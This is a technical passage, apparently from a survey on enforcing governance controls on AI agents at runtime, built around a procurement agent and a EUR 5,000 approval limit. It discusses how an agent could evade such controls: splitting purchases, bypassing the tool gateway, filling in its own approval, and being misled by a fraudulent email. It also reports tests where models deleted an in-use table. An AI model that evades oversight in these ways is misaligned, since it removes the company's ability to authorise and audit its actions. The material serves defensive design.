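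**Scoring runtime enforceability.** The team then asks whether software could apply the control before the action takes effect. Koch gives six criteria, which draw on older work in computer science about the policies that a monitor can enforce:

| Criterion | Favours a runtime control | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must prevent the harm before the action | People can mainly judge the harm afterwards |
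| Observability before the action | Software can read the necessary facts in time | Critical context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy of the rule | The policy fits a crisp operational rule | The policy needs open-ended interpretation |
| Judgement load | Little social or ethical judgement | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | People can correct the action later |
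| Clarity of evidence | The log can show the outcome and who was responsible | The evidence is ambiguous |

The EUR 5,000 rule does well on all six. The amount is in the tool call, the comparison is arithmetic, and the company may not be able to cancel the order once the supplier accepts it. Deciding whether to approve a particular order takes judgement, but the rule leaves that to the head of purchasing, and the software only has to check whether his approval is needed.

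The criteria have no weights or pass mark, and Koch describes them as heuristic. They also omit a condition he states in the text, that the intervention must be tolerable in daily work. A limit of EUR 50 would score as well as one of EUR 5,000 on every criterion in the table, but it would overwhelm the head of purchasing with requests. A team using the rubric should add a seventh question about how often the control will interrupt people.

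**Assigning a layer.** The control then goes to one or more of four layers:

- The governance layer holds the intent, the owners, the thresholds and the exceptions.
- The design-time layer covers decisions that the team makes before the agent runs, such as which tools and logins it gets.
- The runtime layer checks actions as they happen.
- The assurance layer consists of logs, audits, incident reviews and monitoring.

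One requirement can need controls in all four layers. The company sets the EUR 5,000 figure in the governance layer, restricts the agent to the purchasing system at design time, holds large orders at runtime and reviews a sample of them afterwards. Ambiguous or high-impact decisions in any layer go to a human by default.

**Naming the evidence and the owner.** The tuple already has fields for the evidence and the owner, so this step is mostly a check that the entries refer to something real. "Logs" is not adequate evidence if the harness never writes the approval to a log. "The business" is not an adequate owner either, because an auditor needs a person to interview.

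### Five requirements for one procurement agent

Koch tries the method on a procurement agent much like the one ordering scanners. The agent searches approved catalogues, retrieves contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. The hypothetical company has five requirements, including the EUR 5,000 limit.

| Requirement | Runtime enforceability | Where the control goes | Example of evidence |
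|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | High | Design time, by restricting the vendor directory, and runtime, by checking the vendor's ID | Signed trace of the lookup, the decision and the order |
| Purchases above EUR 5,000 need human approval | High | Runtime approval gate | Approval token, requester's identity, time and an immutable log |
| The agent may access only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Design time, through limited credentials, and runtime, through authorisation of specific tools | Permissions issued, access logs and refused actions |
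| Supplier ranking should be fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, audits afterwards and human review of exceptions | Audit reports, explanation template and register of exceptions |
| All actions that change something must be attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Runtime logging, with retention and replay in the assurance layer | Full trace of actor, tool calls, results and policy outcomes |

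"Approved vendors only" makes a good runtime control because a supplier's approval status is known before the agent places an order. The enforcement point checks whether the supplier's ID is on the approved list and acts on the result. The check can be this simple because the purchasing department has already judged the supplier, reviewing its finances and references before adding it to the list. The control is therefore only as good as that judgement. If anyone in purchasing can add a supplier without review, the agent can follow the rule and still order from a company nobody has vetted.

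The ranking requirement has no equivalent list. Suppose the procurement agent ranks three scanner suppliers and places a new firm last because it has no delivery history. That could be sensible caution, or it could mean that new firms never win orders and so never build up a history. Nobody can tell which from a single ranking, so the enforcement point would have nothing to check. The pattern appears only over many orders, which is why Koch relies on audits here. Whether a ranking is contestable also depends on what happens afterwards, since the supplier has to learn of the result and get a person to reconsider it.

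An engineer could still write a precise rule, such as "obtain three quotes and choose the cheapest". Software could easily enforce it, but the three quotes might never include one from the new firm.

Koch rates this requirement as a whole, but it contains three demands, and software can enforce some better than others. An enforcement point cannot check that a ranking is fair, but it can refuse an order if no explanation of the ranking is on file. It could also stop the agent from using a criterion the company has banned, such as the nationality of a supplier's owner. Rating each demand separately would identify these two controls, though the audit would still have to cover fairness.

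The requirement to limit access shows how the layers depend on each other. If the agent has only procurement tools and limited credentials, the runtime check on vendors has to cover only a few ways of making a purchase. If the agent also has a general web browser and a company card, it could bypass the check by buying from any website.

### Tailoring a control catalogue

A company can start with the controls in NIST's SP 800-53, which auditors know how to assess. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) groups them into *baselines*, starting sets for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. The company then tailors its baseline. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PL-11 Baseline Tailoring*, which reproduces the catalogue's guidance, tailoring includes deciding which controls apply, choosing substitutes where necessary,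 filling in the blanks left in controls and adding controls. An overlay is a set of tailoring decisions made once for a whole class of systems.

AU-3, which covers the content of audit records, is a good control to test on an agent. It appears in all three baselines and requires six items in each record. The guidance in Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* suggests "user or process identifiers" for both the source of an event and the identities involved. A conventional record can therefore meet AU-3 by listing the procurement agent's service account, without naming any person.

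Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, reinterprets 20 of the catalogue's controls for chains of agents working for US federal agencies. Under this reading, AU-3 calls for the full delegation chain, along with the intent behind it and the policy in force. Applied to the scanner order, tailoring along these lines would change the record roughly as follows:

| AU-3 item | Conventional record | Record tailored to an agent |
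|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Order created | Order proposed, held, approved or created |
| Time | When the system created the order | Also when the agent proposed it and when the approval arrived |
| Place | The purchasing system | Also the enforcement point that checked it |
| Source | The service account | The particular agent and task |
| Outcome | Success | The decision, the rule version behind it and the result in the purchasing system |
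| Identities | The service account | The warehouse manager, both agents and the head of purchasing |

The six headings stay the same, so an auditor who knows AU-3 can still use them. The tailoring defines what counts as a complete answer under each heading.

How binding the tailoring is depends on which part of a control it changes. It can change the requirement itself, fill in a blank, or add to the explanatory discussion. NIST (2026) tailors 11 controls as examples in its outline of the overlay for predictive AI. All 11 add to the discussion, and none changes the requirement. Only RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, also fills in a blank, specifying scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that the organisation sets according to risk. For AC-6, on least privilege, the added discussion explains that the principle also covers AI agents and suggests that organisations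 consider separate, unshared identities for certain automated services.

AU-3 has no blank for a company to fill in. If an overlay for agents only added a paragraph discussing delegation chains, a company could keep logging the service account and argue that it met the control as written. The overlay would have to change the control's wording or add a requirement to make the warehouse manager's name mandatory.

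One strength of this route is that the catalogue requires organisations to explain their choices. Open Security Architecture's *AU-02 Event Logging* reproduces the event logging control, which requires a rationale for the types of event an organisation chooses to log. Security plans must also give a rationale for any tailoring decision, and a designated official must approve the plan, according to grokify's *PL*, an online copy of the planning controls. If the company decided to log only successful orders, it would have to record its reason and get an official's approval.

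But NIST wrote the catalogue for security and privacy, and the overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An agent that uses valid credentials to order EUR 7,200 of scanners hasn't obviously breached any of these. The company could express its spending limit through AC-3, the control for enforcing access permissions, but fair supplier ranking has no natural place in the catalogue. The overlay for agents, still unpublished, is the last of five planned volumes, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. It planned to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but its project page still listed neither in late October.

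### Assigning each function to software

Another approach is to assign a software component to each of the framework's functions. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) does this for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. AAGATE is an open-source platform for running agents on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of computers.

For Govern, AAGATE accepts only software with a verified signature, authenticates connections between components and uses a language model to translate regulations and company rules into machine-readable policy. For Map, it keeps a registry of agents and sends every external action through a single gateway. For Measure, monitoring software scores unusual or prohibited behaviour. For Manage, a separate "shadow" agent re-examines the plans of high-risk agents, and an orchestrating agent that receives a critical alert can cut off another agent's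 network access.

In AAGATE, the procurement agent would send its proposed order to a queue. The gateway would pick it up, check it against policies such as lists of permitted actions and limits on their frequency, carry it out if it passed, and log both the request and the response. This single gateway is a sensible place for the EUR 5,000 rule because the company can check all of an agent's external actions there. Someone still has to write the rule, since the behaviour monitors wouldn't catch an order for twelve scanners, which looks normal.

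The functions are also too broad to determine which component a company needs. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns Govern to a five-level permission system, receipts for delegated authority, human approval gates and an append-only log. Both this paper and AAGATE include records, but the other components have little in common with AAGATE's signed software and authenticated connections. Both assignments are defensible, so a buyer who learns that a product "implements Govern" still doesn't know whether it can put a purchase order on hold.

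Huang and colleagues assign ownership in tables that show who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each activity. One entry makes executives accountable for human approval gates and the thresholds of the kill switch, but oddly lists the orchestrating agent that operates the switch as responsible for the work. A company adopting the tables should list a person as responsible instead.

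### Coverage on paper

Vendors and papers often include a *crosswalk*, a table that matches a system's features to the clauses of several frameworks. A crosswalk helps a company avoid building a separate log for each framework. An empty cell reveals a gap, but a filled cell is much weaker evidence, because it may mean only that somebody saw a connection between a feature and a clause.

AAGATE's crosswalk matches six groups of features to the NIST functions, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. Its last column, headed "evidence", mostly refers to sections of the paper itself. Only one of the column's six entries names something the running system would produce, namely ledger events. Two of the six rows cite ISO/IEC 42001 clauses numbered 8.5 to 8.7, which don't exist because the standard's chapter on operation ends at 8.4.

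*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) shows a similar gap across a collection of agents. It describes each agent in a structured inventory and applies rules that recommend controls. For an agent with high autonomy and powerful tools, for example, it recommends least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logging. The rules recommend at least one family of controls for every family of risks, but the agents scored poorly on auditability because little of the necessary logging and retention was visible in them. Mean scores ranged from 21.0 out of 100 for agents that retrieve documents to answer questions to 34.6 for coding agents.

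Cuneo and colleagues grade each capability for the specific use as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated, and accept "sufficient" only with evidence. In their example, a fictional bank has working payment services, but the connection between those services and its new assistant is graded "not yet demonstrated". The bank therefore authorises further engineering and testing and doesn't deploy the assistant. By the same standard, an approval feature in purchasing software would be "not yet demonstrated" until a test had shown that it stopped an order for EUR 7,200.

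Nobody has shown that a company using Koch's method, AI-GRACE or AAGATE ends up with better controls than one whose engineers read the purchasing policy carefully. Koch calls his work a position and method paper and reports no trial. Cuneo and colleagues state that nobody has validated AI-GRACE empirically. AAGATE has a working prototype, but the paper illustrates it with screenshots and doesn't measure whether it improves control.

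Koch's procurement case can't settle this, because he both wrote and scored the requirements. Most engineers would place the spending limit and the vendor list at runtime without a rubric. The method would be more valuable for harder cases, such as deciding which systems an agent "needs". A simple first test would be to have several reviewers score the same requirements separately and see how often they agree. For a fuller trial, Koch proposes measuring whether controls preserve the original meaning, how often they stop harmful and harmless actions, whether they cover whole paths, how much delay and extra review they add, and whether an outsider can later establish which rule applied.

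### What a narrow rule loses

Koch calls preserving the original meaning *policy fidelity*. Every translation in this section narrows that meaning in some way, and an enforcement point can work flawlessly while enforcing less than the company intended.

The goal for the scanners was that spending is authorised. The rule compares a number with 5,000, and there are several ways for the two to come apart:

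- An order for EUR 4,900 before tax comes to EUR 5,831 with German VAT at 19%. The policy may not specify which figure counts.
- A software subscription at EUR 450 a month looks small, but a two-year contract commits the company to EUR 10,800.
- The total $m$ covers one task. If the warehouse manager asks for six scanners today and six tomorrow, each task stays under the limit.
- If the rule asks only for "human approval", the warehouse manager might approve her own request.

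None of these requires a malicious agent or faulty software. They are also hard to find in the records, which would show that the agent complied every time.

For spending, a precise rule with known gaps is better than having a language model assess each order against the broad wording, provided that somebody is responsible for the gaps. A model might well detect that a subscription is a two-year commitment, but its assessments could vary between similar orders, and the auditor would have no fixed rule to test.

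Koch includes a named owner in every tuple, and that owner should answer for the objective as well as the rule. A finance director who is responsible only for the rule "orders above EUR 5,000 need approval" has done her job when the software enforces it, but if she is responsible for the objective "spending is authorised", she also has to check for spending the rule may miss, such as subscriptions.

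The company should also record its reason each time it narrows a requirement, as SP 800-53 already requires for tailoring. For example, it could write a short entry stating that the rule covers purchase orders but not card payments because the agent has no card, and that the finance director accepted this in March. If someone gives the agent a card in September, engineers can see from the entry that the reason for excluding card payments no longer holds. Without the entry, a new engineer couldn't tell whether the exclusion was deliberate, or know that it depended on the agent having no card.

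Starting from the agent instead of the framework can expose gaps before anyone writes the rule. Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025), in *AGENTSAFE*, regard the NIST framework as too general for the specific risks of agents. They list every tool and resource an agent can use, match each one to risks in a register, and then link those risks to policy rules. A list of every way the procurement agent can commit money would include subscriptions and changes to existing orders, which a reader of Map 3.5 would have no particular reason to consider. Their method works best alongside Koch's, because the list of tools shows how the agent can spend but not how much the company is willing to permit.

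These records can become a formality. An owner responsible for 200 controls may sign whatever an engineer sends her, and a recorded reason such as "accepted for business reasons" is useless. Companies can limit the burden by writing full entries only for controls over money, personal data and other matters where mistakes are hard to reverse.

Periodic review catches some of what the owner missed. Cuneo and colleagues propose reassessing a use case whenever its models, tools, data, costs, obligations, scale or authority change. They would let a company restrict an agent immediately as a protective measure but require a new decision before expanding what it may do. A fixed review date is also useful because prices and habits drift without any single change that would prompt a review. The reviewer should compare a sample of actual spending, including spending that never triggered the rule, with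 the original objective.

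## Which requirements can be enforced while an agent runs

Koch's test of whether software can enforce a requirement draws on older research into monitors, programs that watch another program as it runs. The basic result comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers monitors that check each step a program is about to take and end the run if the step would break a policy. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, policies under which a specified bad event never occurs, such as "No order above EUR 5,000 without prior approval". Even with better software, a monitor of this kind couldn't enforce "Supplier ranking should be fair", because that isn't a safety property.

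### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

The proof starts from what the monitor knows when it has to decide. It has the steps so far and the one proposed next. It has neither the steps that would follow nor the other runs that the program might have produced. Write $\hat{P}(u)$ for "run $u$ is acceptable" and $uv$ for run $u$ continued by further steps $v$. Schneider derives three conditions that a policy must meet before such a monitor can enforce it:

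- The policy judges each run by itself. A set of runs complies exactly when $\hat{P}(u)$ is true for every run $u$ in the set.
- No later step can repair a violation. If $\hat{P}(u)$ is false, then $\hat{P}(uv)$ is false for every $v$. The program might halt at any moment, so a monitor that let a violation through in the hope of a later repair might never get the repair.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never reach a point at which to stop the run.

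A policy that meets all three is a safety property. The EUR 5,000 rule qualifies because it requires approval before the order. If the company also accepted approval up to a week afterwards, an order placed without approval could still become compliant. The monitor could then enforce the policy only by applying a stricter one, such as requiring approval in advance. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a policy this way, but it then stops some runs that the original policy allows.

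"Every approval request eventually gets an answer" is unenforceable for a different reason. No finite wait proves a violation, because even after three weeks of silence an answer could arrive tomorrow. Adding a deadline of two working days turns the requirement into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce it. Ending the agent's run on the second day neither makes the head of purchasing reply nor stops the deadline from passing. Schneider acknowledges that no monitor can enforce certain safety properties, and deadlines are an example that companies are likely to encounter.

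A monitor can also take earlier steps into account. In one of Schneider's examples, a policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Basin (2012) likewise classifies access rules that depend on history as safety properties. A similar rule could stop the procurement agent from emailing any supplier after the agent has opened a rival's confidential quote, even though the company allows each action by itself.

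### What changes when the monitor can alter actions

Many enforcement points for agents let the run continue. They block one tool call and let the agent try something else, or they change the call before it goes through. Schneider saw no material difference between stopping a program and replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one. But later researchers proved that a monitor able to withhold actions and insert its own can enforce some policies beyond safety properties.

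Suppose the company requires every budget reservation to have a matching order, so that no money stays blocked needlessly. If the agent reserves EUR 3,000 and then places the order, the run violates the policy between the two steps. A monitor that can only stop runs would have to block the reservation, so the agent could never complete both steps. If the monitor can alter runs, it could withhold the reservation until the agent proposes the order, and then release both. This works only if the agent can continue without the real result of the reservation and the systems reliably carry out both steps on release.

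Inserting actions also helps enforce the deadline. If nobody answers the request within two days, the enforcement point could refuse the order itself or forward the request to a deputy.

Testing a single run doesn't show whether an agent is fair across many cases. The same run, with a new supplier ranked last, can belong to a fair set of rankings or an unfair one, and a test of that run alone would return the same result either way. Schneider argues similarly that whether a program's output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been in other runs.

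The company could treat a quarter's purchases as one run and enforce a quota, such as no more than 60% of orders to any one supplier. But two established firms could share all the orders under that quota while every new firm still came last. Because the quota isn't equivalent to the original requirement, it can't replace the audits.

### Where enforcement points sit

Schneider's monitor has access to every relevant step, whereas a real enforcement point has access only to what passes through it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, treat the tool call as the moment when software must decide whether an agent has the authority to act. The model's choice of tool is only an input to that decision. Software can make the check in several places, with different information available in each:

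| Enforcement point | Information available about an order | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's input and output | The manager's request, retrieved documents and the proposed tool call | The order's final result and spending by other agents |
| The tool gateway, which passes calls on to other systems | The supplier, the amount and any history the gateway keeps | Actions that bypass the gateway |
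| The credential service, which issues logins and access tokens | Which agent wants access, to which system, and perhaps for whom | The amount, and how the agent later uses the token |
| The target system, here the purchasing system | The order and all other orders in the same system | The original request, the full delegation chain and purchases made elsewhere |

Checks on the model's text are good at finding content such as personal data, but weaker at accounting for the context in which the agent wrote it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that a content filter can find a social security number in an email but cannot tell that the agent had previously read confidential deal data.

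The credential service can block a whole type of action, such as changes to payroll, but it is less suited to enforcing spending limits. Surapani and colleagues note that permissions in OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, are often as broad as "send email", without a recipient or a purpose. A newer extension lets a request specify details of a particular transaction, which could include the order amount, but the purchasing system would still have to check that the order matched those details.

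A tool gateway like AAGATE's suits the EUR 5,000 rule, but an agent that can write and run code might bypass the gateway by calling the purchasing system directly, or by placing five orders inside a script that the gateway treats as one step. The company can reduce this risk by configuring the purchasing system to accept agents' orders only from the gateway. A second check in the purchasing system would also cover orders from other agents and from employees.

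Kaptein and colleagues distinguish checks that the agent chooses to request from checks that every action must pass, and only checks that every action must pass can guarantee enforcement. The choice of layer for a check matters more than they suggest, because a rule can use only the information available at its layer. They treat this choice as an engineering detail as long as no action escapes the check, but a credential service that never receives the payment amount can't apply a spending limit, even if every request passes through it.

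Tallam identifies seven points at which software could intervene: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, fills in the arguments, executes the call, receives the result and completes the audit record. A check on the plan could catch an agent that intends to split a purchase by ordering six scanners now and six after lunch. Few agent platforms let outside software inspect the plan, though all of them let it check the call. Most companies will therefore have to detect split purchases from the orders as they arrive.

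### Why checking one order at a time fails

Suppose the warehouse needs EUR 8,000 worth of label printers, and the procurement agent places two orders of EUR 4,000 with one vendor. A rule that checks each order separately against the EUR 5,000 limit allows both, although together they exceed it by EUR 3,000. Lowering the limit to EUR 2,000 would catch these two orders but not four orders of EUR 2,000 each, and it would send many harmless purchases to the head of purchasing.

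The rule has to take the earlier order into account. Kaptein and colleagues define a rule over paths as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including registered details such as its purpose and owner. Its path so far, $P_i = (s_1, \ldots, s_i)$, records the type, input and output of each step. The proposed action $s^*$ has a type and an input but no output yet. The shared state $\Sigma$ contains facts about the company's other agents that aren't in this agent's path. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate rule $j$.

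For the printers, let $c$ be the amount already committed to the vendor, taken from $P_i$ and $\Sigma$, and let $a$ be the amount of the proposed order. The rule could be:

$$
\pi =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } c + a > 5000 \text{ and no approval covers this order} \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

When the agent proposes the first order, $c + a$ is 4,000 and the result is 0. When it proposes the second, $c + a$ is 8,000 and the result is 1, so the enforcement point holds the order for approval. A running total per vendor is enough for this check, so the enforcement point doesn't need to reread the whole path each time.

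The company still has to decide which orders count towards $c$. A total for one task, like $m$ in the earlier spending rule, misses a purchase split across two tasks. If $c$ covers everything bought from the vendor that month, the rule catches the split purchase but also holds an unrelated order from another department. According to Surapani and colleagues, limits on such accumulated effects and runtime enforcement itself are the two main unresolved gaps in authorising agents.

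If two agents propose their orders at the same moment, both checks may read $c = 0$ and pass. Kaptein and colleagues describe an implementation by Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. When many agents run at once, its shared state can lag behind events, so the implementation can miss violations. For spending, the software should add the amount to the total as part of the check, before any other check can read the total.

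The rule also needs the words "covers this order". One of the paper's example policies requires a human approval somewhere in the path before a high-risk agent takes an external action, so approval for EUR 200 of labels could also permit an EUR 8,000 order later in the same task. The rule should require an approval that names the vendor and the amount.

### Existing methods as special cases

Kaptein and colleagues treat ordinary access control as a special case of their function, in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action, not on the path, the input or the shared state. The function returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it isn't. This describes simple permission lists well, but some access control also uses attributes of the request and could therefore check the amount of a single order.

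The paper's abstract also calls prompt instructions a special case, but the body argues more convincingly that they aren't a case at all. An instruction such as "never spend more than EUR 5,000" makes a large order less likely, but nothing checks the order if the agent proposes it anyway. Human approval is an action that a rule can require, not a rule itself.

Most rules return only 0 or 1. Some return values in between, such as a score for sending data outside the company that rises with the sensitivity of what the agent has read. The paper combines the rules' results into one score:

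$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

If ten rules each return 0.05, the combined score is about 0.40. The authors warn that many low scores can therefore block an action that no single rule would block. The formula also treats the rules as independent, although several might respond to the same feature of an order.

The paper reports no experiments. Kyvvu's scores rate severity, and nobody has yet matched them to actual rates of violation. A spending limit can be enforced without probabilities, though. Requiring the function to be deterministic is more useful to an auditor, because she can then rerun it on the recorded inputs and get the same result.

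### Authority through a delegation chain

An order can be within the spending limit even though the agent had no right to place it. Tallam determines that right from the delegation chain. Each person or agent in the chain has a set of capabilities $K_i$. A capability is permission to perform an operation on a resource, under certain conditions and for a limited time. After removing expired capabilities, the software takes the intersection:

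$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i$$

The acting agent may therefore do only what everyone in the chain may do. Suppose the warehouse manager asks a planning agent for scanners, and it passes the task to a purchasing agent that serves the whole company:

| Capability | Manager ($K_0$) | Planning agent ($K_1$) | Purchasing agent ($K_2$) | Effective authority ($K^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the catalogue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
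| Order warehouse equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approve staff leave | Yes | No | No | No |
| Order company cars | No | No | Yes | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | No | No | Yes | No |

If a fraudulent email persuades the purchasing agent to change a supplier's bank details during this task, the software blocks the change because the manager couldn't have authorised it. Without the intersection, the agent's own account would have been enough to make the change. Security researchers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with broad authority misuses it on behalf of someone with less.

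Tallam also requires each link to pass on only capabilities that it holds, $K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$. If every link did so, $K^*$ would equal the last set. The intersection still matters for agents with permissions of their own, as in the table, and for permissions that expire. Suppose the manager delegates for an hour at 9:00, and the planning agent passes the task on for an hour at 9:45. At 10:15 the purchasing agent's permission is still valid, but the manager's delegation has expired, so $K^*$ no longer includes that permission.

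When capabilities limit order amounts, the software has to compare the orders that each capability permits, so that the lower limit applies. If the manager may order up to EUR 10,000 and the purchasing agent up to EUR 5,000, these are two different capabilities, and a literal intersection of the manager's and agent's capabilities would contain neither.

An intersection also can't add authority, so adding the head of purchasing to the chain wouldn't enable the manager's EUR 7,200 order if she had no permission for orders of that size. The company should instead permit her to place such orders on condition that he approves them. In Tallam's procedure, a missing capability leads to refusal, while an unmet condition can lead to a request for approval. The intersection doesn't catch split orders, because the agent has permission to place each one, so the company also needs path rules.

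### Outcomes beyond allow and deny

Tallam argues that an enforcement point needs six outcomes beyond allowing or denying an action:

| Outcome | What happens | Procurement example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until some question is resolved | The software rechecks the manager's permissions |
| Escalate | A person or a higher authority decides | The head of purchasing reviews the EUR 7,200 order |
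| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer capabilities | After reading a confidential quote, it can no longer email suppliers |
| Modify | The software rewrites the action | A reference code replaces a bank account number |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, up to a deadline | The order waits for a credit check on the supplier |
| Rollback | The software returns the agent to an earlier state and reverses its actions | The company cancels an order with the wrong delivery address |

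Pause and defer overlap, so a company could probably manage with just one. Modify is risky for purchases. Cutting the order from twelve scanners to eight would reduce the total to EUR 4,800 and satisfy the rule, but the warehouse would be four scanners short. In Tallam's design, the agent continues as if the modified order were its own, so the manager might not learn of the change until delivery.

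Rollback depends on other systems and people. A supplier may refuse to cancel an order, and nobody can unsend an email. Tallam therefore wants policies to classify actions by whether the company can reverse them and to require explicit permission for those it can't.

Tallam built the part of the system that makes decisions and tested it on simulated agents and infrastructure. The software calculated the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a capability that the delegator didn't have. With 32 policy clauses and chains of 1 to 16 links, a decision took between 4.9 and 15.4 microseconds on average, and 99% of decisions took less than 20 microseconds. Agents' actions typically take a tenth of a second to several seconds, so the calculation itself would add no noticeable delay.

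These tests show that the software follows its own definitions and runs quickly, but not that it would stop a real agent from misusing a real purchasing system. The timings leave out database lookups and the hours that a human approval can take. They are also noisy, since chains of one link took 11.0 microseconds on average and chains of four took only 4.9, although longer chains should take more work. Tallam leaves a test with live agents to future work.

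### Charging actions to a risk budget

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes an alternative to yes-or-no permission, modelled on how insurers set money aside for possible claims. The company gives an agent a risk budget, and each risky action uses up part of it. When an action would use more than the remaining budget, the software carries out a safer one instead.

When the software substitutes another step for an agent's action, the step depends on the type of action. The software previews a change to an existing record instead of making it, logs a description of a deletion instead of carrying it out, and drafts a large payment for a person to approve. It asks a person to decide on any commitment to an outside party, such as a purchase order. Reading data, adding records and making payments below a fixed cap need no substitute.

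Every action goes through three steps:

1. **Quote.** The software estimates how much more the company could lose from the action than from its substitute, and adds a safety margin. The result is the action's reserve, $\bar{c}$.
2. **Bind.** If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and issues a token that permits only this action. The deduction is indivisible, so two agents can't spend the same money.
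3. **Commit.** Before acting, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed since the quote. If something has, it needs a new quote or uses the substitute.

The remaining budget before action $t$ is the starting budget minus all earlier reserves, whether or not any losses occurred:

$$B_t = B_0 - \sum_{s<t} \bar{c}_s$$

Chen derives a guarantee from this. Let $\alpha_s$ be the greatest probability that the loss from action $s$ exceeds its reserve. If these probabilities add up to at most $\alpha$, then the probability that total losses ever exceed total reserves is also at most $\alpha$. For 100 actions with a probability of 0.05% each, it would be at most 5%. The guarantee assumes that the reserves are large enough, and companies have little loss data to check this for most agent actions.

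Chen tested the method on database maintenance, simulated customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline conversations. The budget needed to permit half of the proposed activity (weighted by type and size where applicable) ranged from 289 units for refunds to 6,457 for database maintenance. The difference mostly reflects how damaging and irreversible Chen assumed the worst actions to be in each setting.

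The refund simulation gives the best evidence that a budget can improve on a fixed limit. A budget of 700 units permitted 77% of the activity at an average loss of $147, compared with 75% at an average loss of $287 under a fixed limit. However, the simulation had only five scenarios, and Chen set the losses for wrongly paying or refusing a refund.

In the database tests, the results depended mostly on the budget. Across 360 recorded runs, a budget of 5,250 units prevented all losses but also blocked every action that carried a charge. A budget of 6,500 units was large enough to allow the most dangerous action and offered little protection against it. At that budget, 53% of the runs included a destructive action, and the average loss was $947, compared with $988 to $1,226 without any control, depending on the model.

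Chen also ran three language models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500 units, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, which isn't surprising because the harmful actions required far more than that. With 6,500 units, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five of their attempts, and the third did so in two of five.

An agent can also get around a risk budget by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. In one test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. Ten $50 coupons paid out the same amount without needing any reserve, because each was within the cap for small payments. Chen fixed this by adding up payments to the same customer over a period and calculating the reserve for the whole group before releasing any of them. The two EUR 4,000 orders need the same fix, so a system with a risk budget still has to track earlier actions.

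A risk budget also can't replace the EUR 5,000 limit, because the company requires the head of purchasing to approve large commitments whether or not they are risky. An order for twelve scanners from a reliable supplier might carry almost no expected loss, in which case the budget would let it through without his approval. A budget would be more useful below the limit. For example, the agent could try a few new suppliers with small orders and, once the budget runs out, refer the next one to a person.

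## Writing the rules and testing whether they work

Somebody must write the EUR 5,000 limit as code before an enforcement point can apply it. Companies can use a general rule language such as Amazon's Cedar or the open-source engine Open Policy Agent's language, Rego. The enforcement point sends a description of each proposed action to the rule engine, which applies the rules and returns a decision without using the agent's language model.

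### The EUR 5,000 limit in Rego

The spending rule needs three outcomes: allow, escalate and deny. In Rego it could look like this, with comments after each # that the engine ignores:

```rego
package purchasing                            # a name for this rule set

default decision := "deny"                    # the answer if no rule applies

decision := "allow" if {                      # rule 1: small orders
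    input.action == "create_purchase_order"   # the agent wants to place an order
    input.task_total <= 5000                  # the task stays within the limit
}

decision := "escalate" if {                   # rule 2: large orders, no answer yet
    input.action == "create_purchase_order"
    input.task_total > 5000                   # the task would exceed the limit
    not input.approval                        # nobody has answered
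}

decision := "allow" if {                      # rule 3: large orders with approval
    input.action == "create_purchase_order"
    input.task_total > 5000
    input.approval.answer == "yes"
    input.approval.approver == "head-of-purchasing"
    input.approval.order == input.order       # he approved exactly this order
}
```

Here `input` is the enforcement point's description of the proposed action, and `task_total` is the task's running total, including this order. A rule applies only if every line between its braces holds. For the twelve scanners, the enforcement point sends this request:

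```json
{
  "action": "create_purchase_order",
  "order": {"supplier": "S-118", "item": "scanner", "quantity": 12, "amount": 7200},
  "task_total": 7200
}
```

Rule 1 does not apply because 7,200 is more than 5,000. Rule 3 does not apply because the request contains no approval. Rule 2 applies, so the engine returns `"escalate"`, and the enforcement point holds the order and asks the head of purchasing to approve it. If he agrees, the enforcement point sends the request again with his answer attached, and rule 3 allows it. If he refuses, no rule applies and the engine denies the request by default.

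Cedar's decision is always allow or deny, but Cedar also reports which rules led to it. An enforcement point that uses Cedar can therefore detect a refusal under the spending rule and turn it into a request for approval.

The engine cannot check the facts it receives. If the agent could fill in the `approval` field, it could approve its own order, so the enforcement point must take the approval from the approval software and the total from the company's records. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for its rule engine, which a later version of the paper calls FORGE. The engine's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the check and the facts in each request are true.

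### Default denial, conflicts and failures

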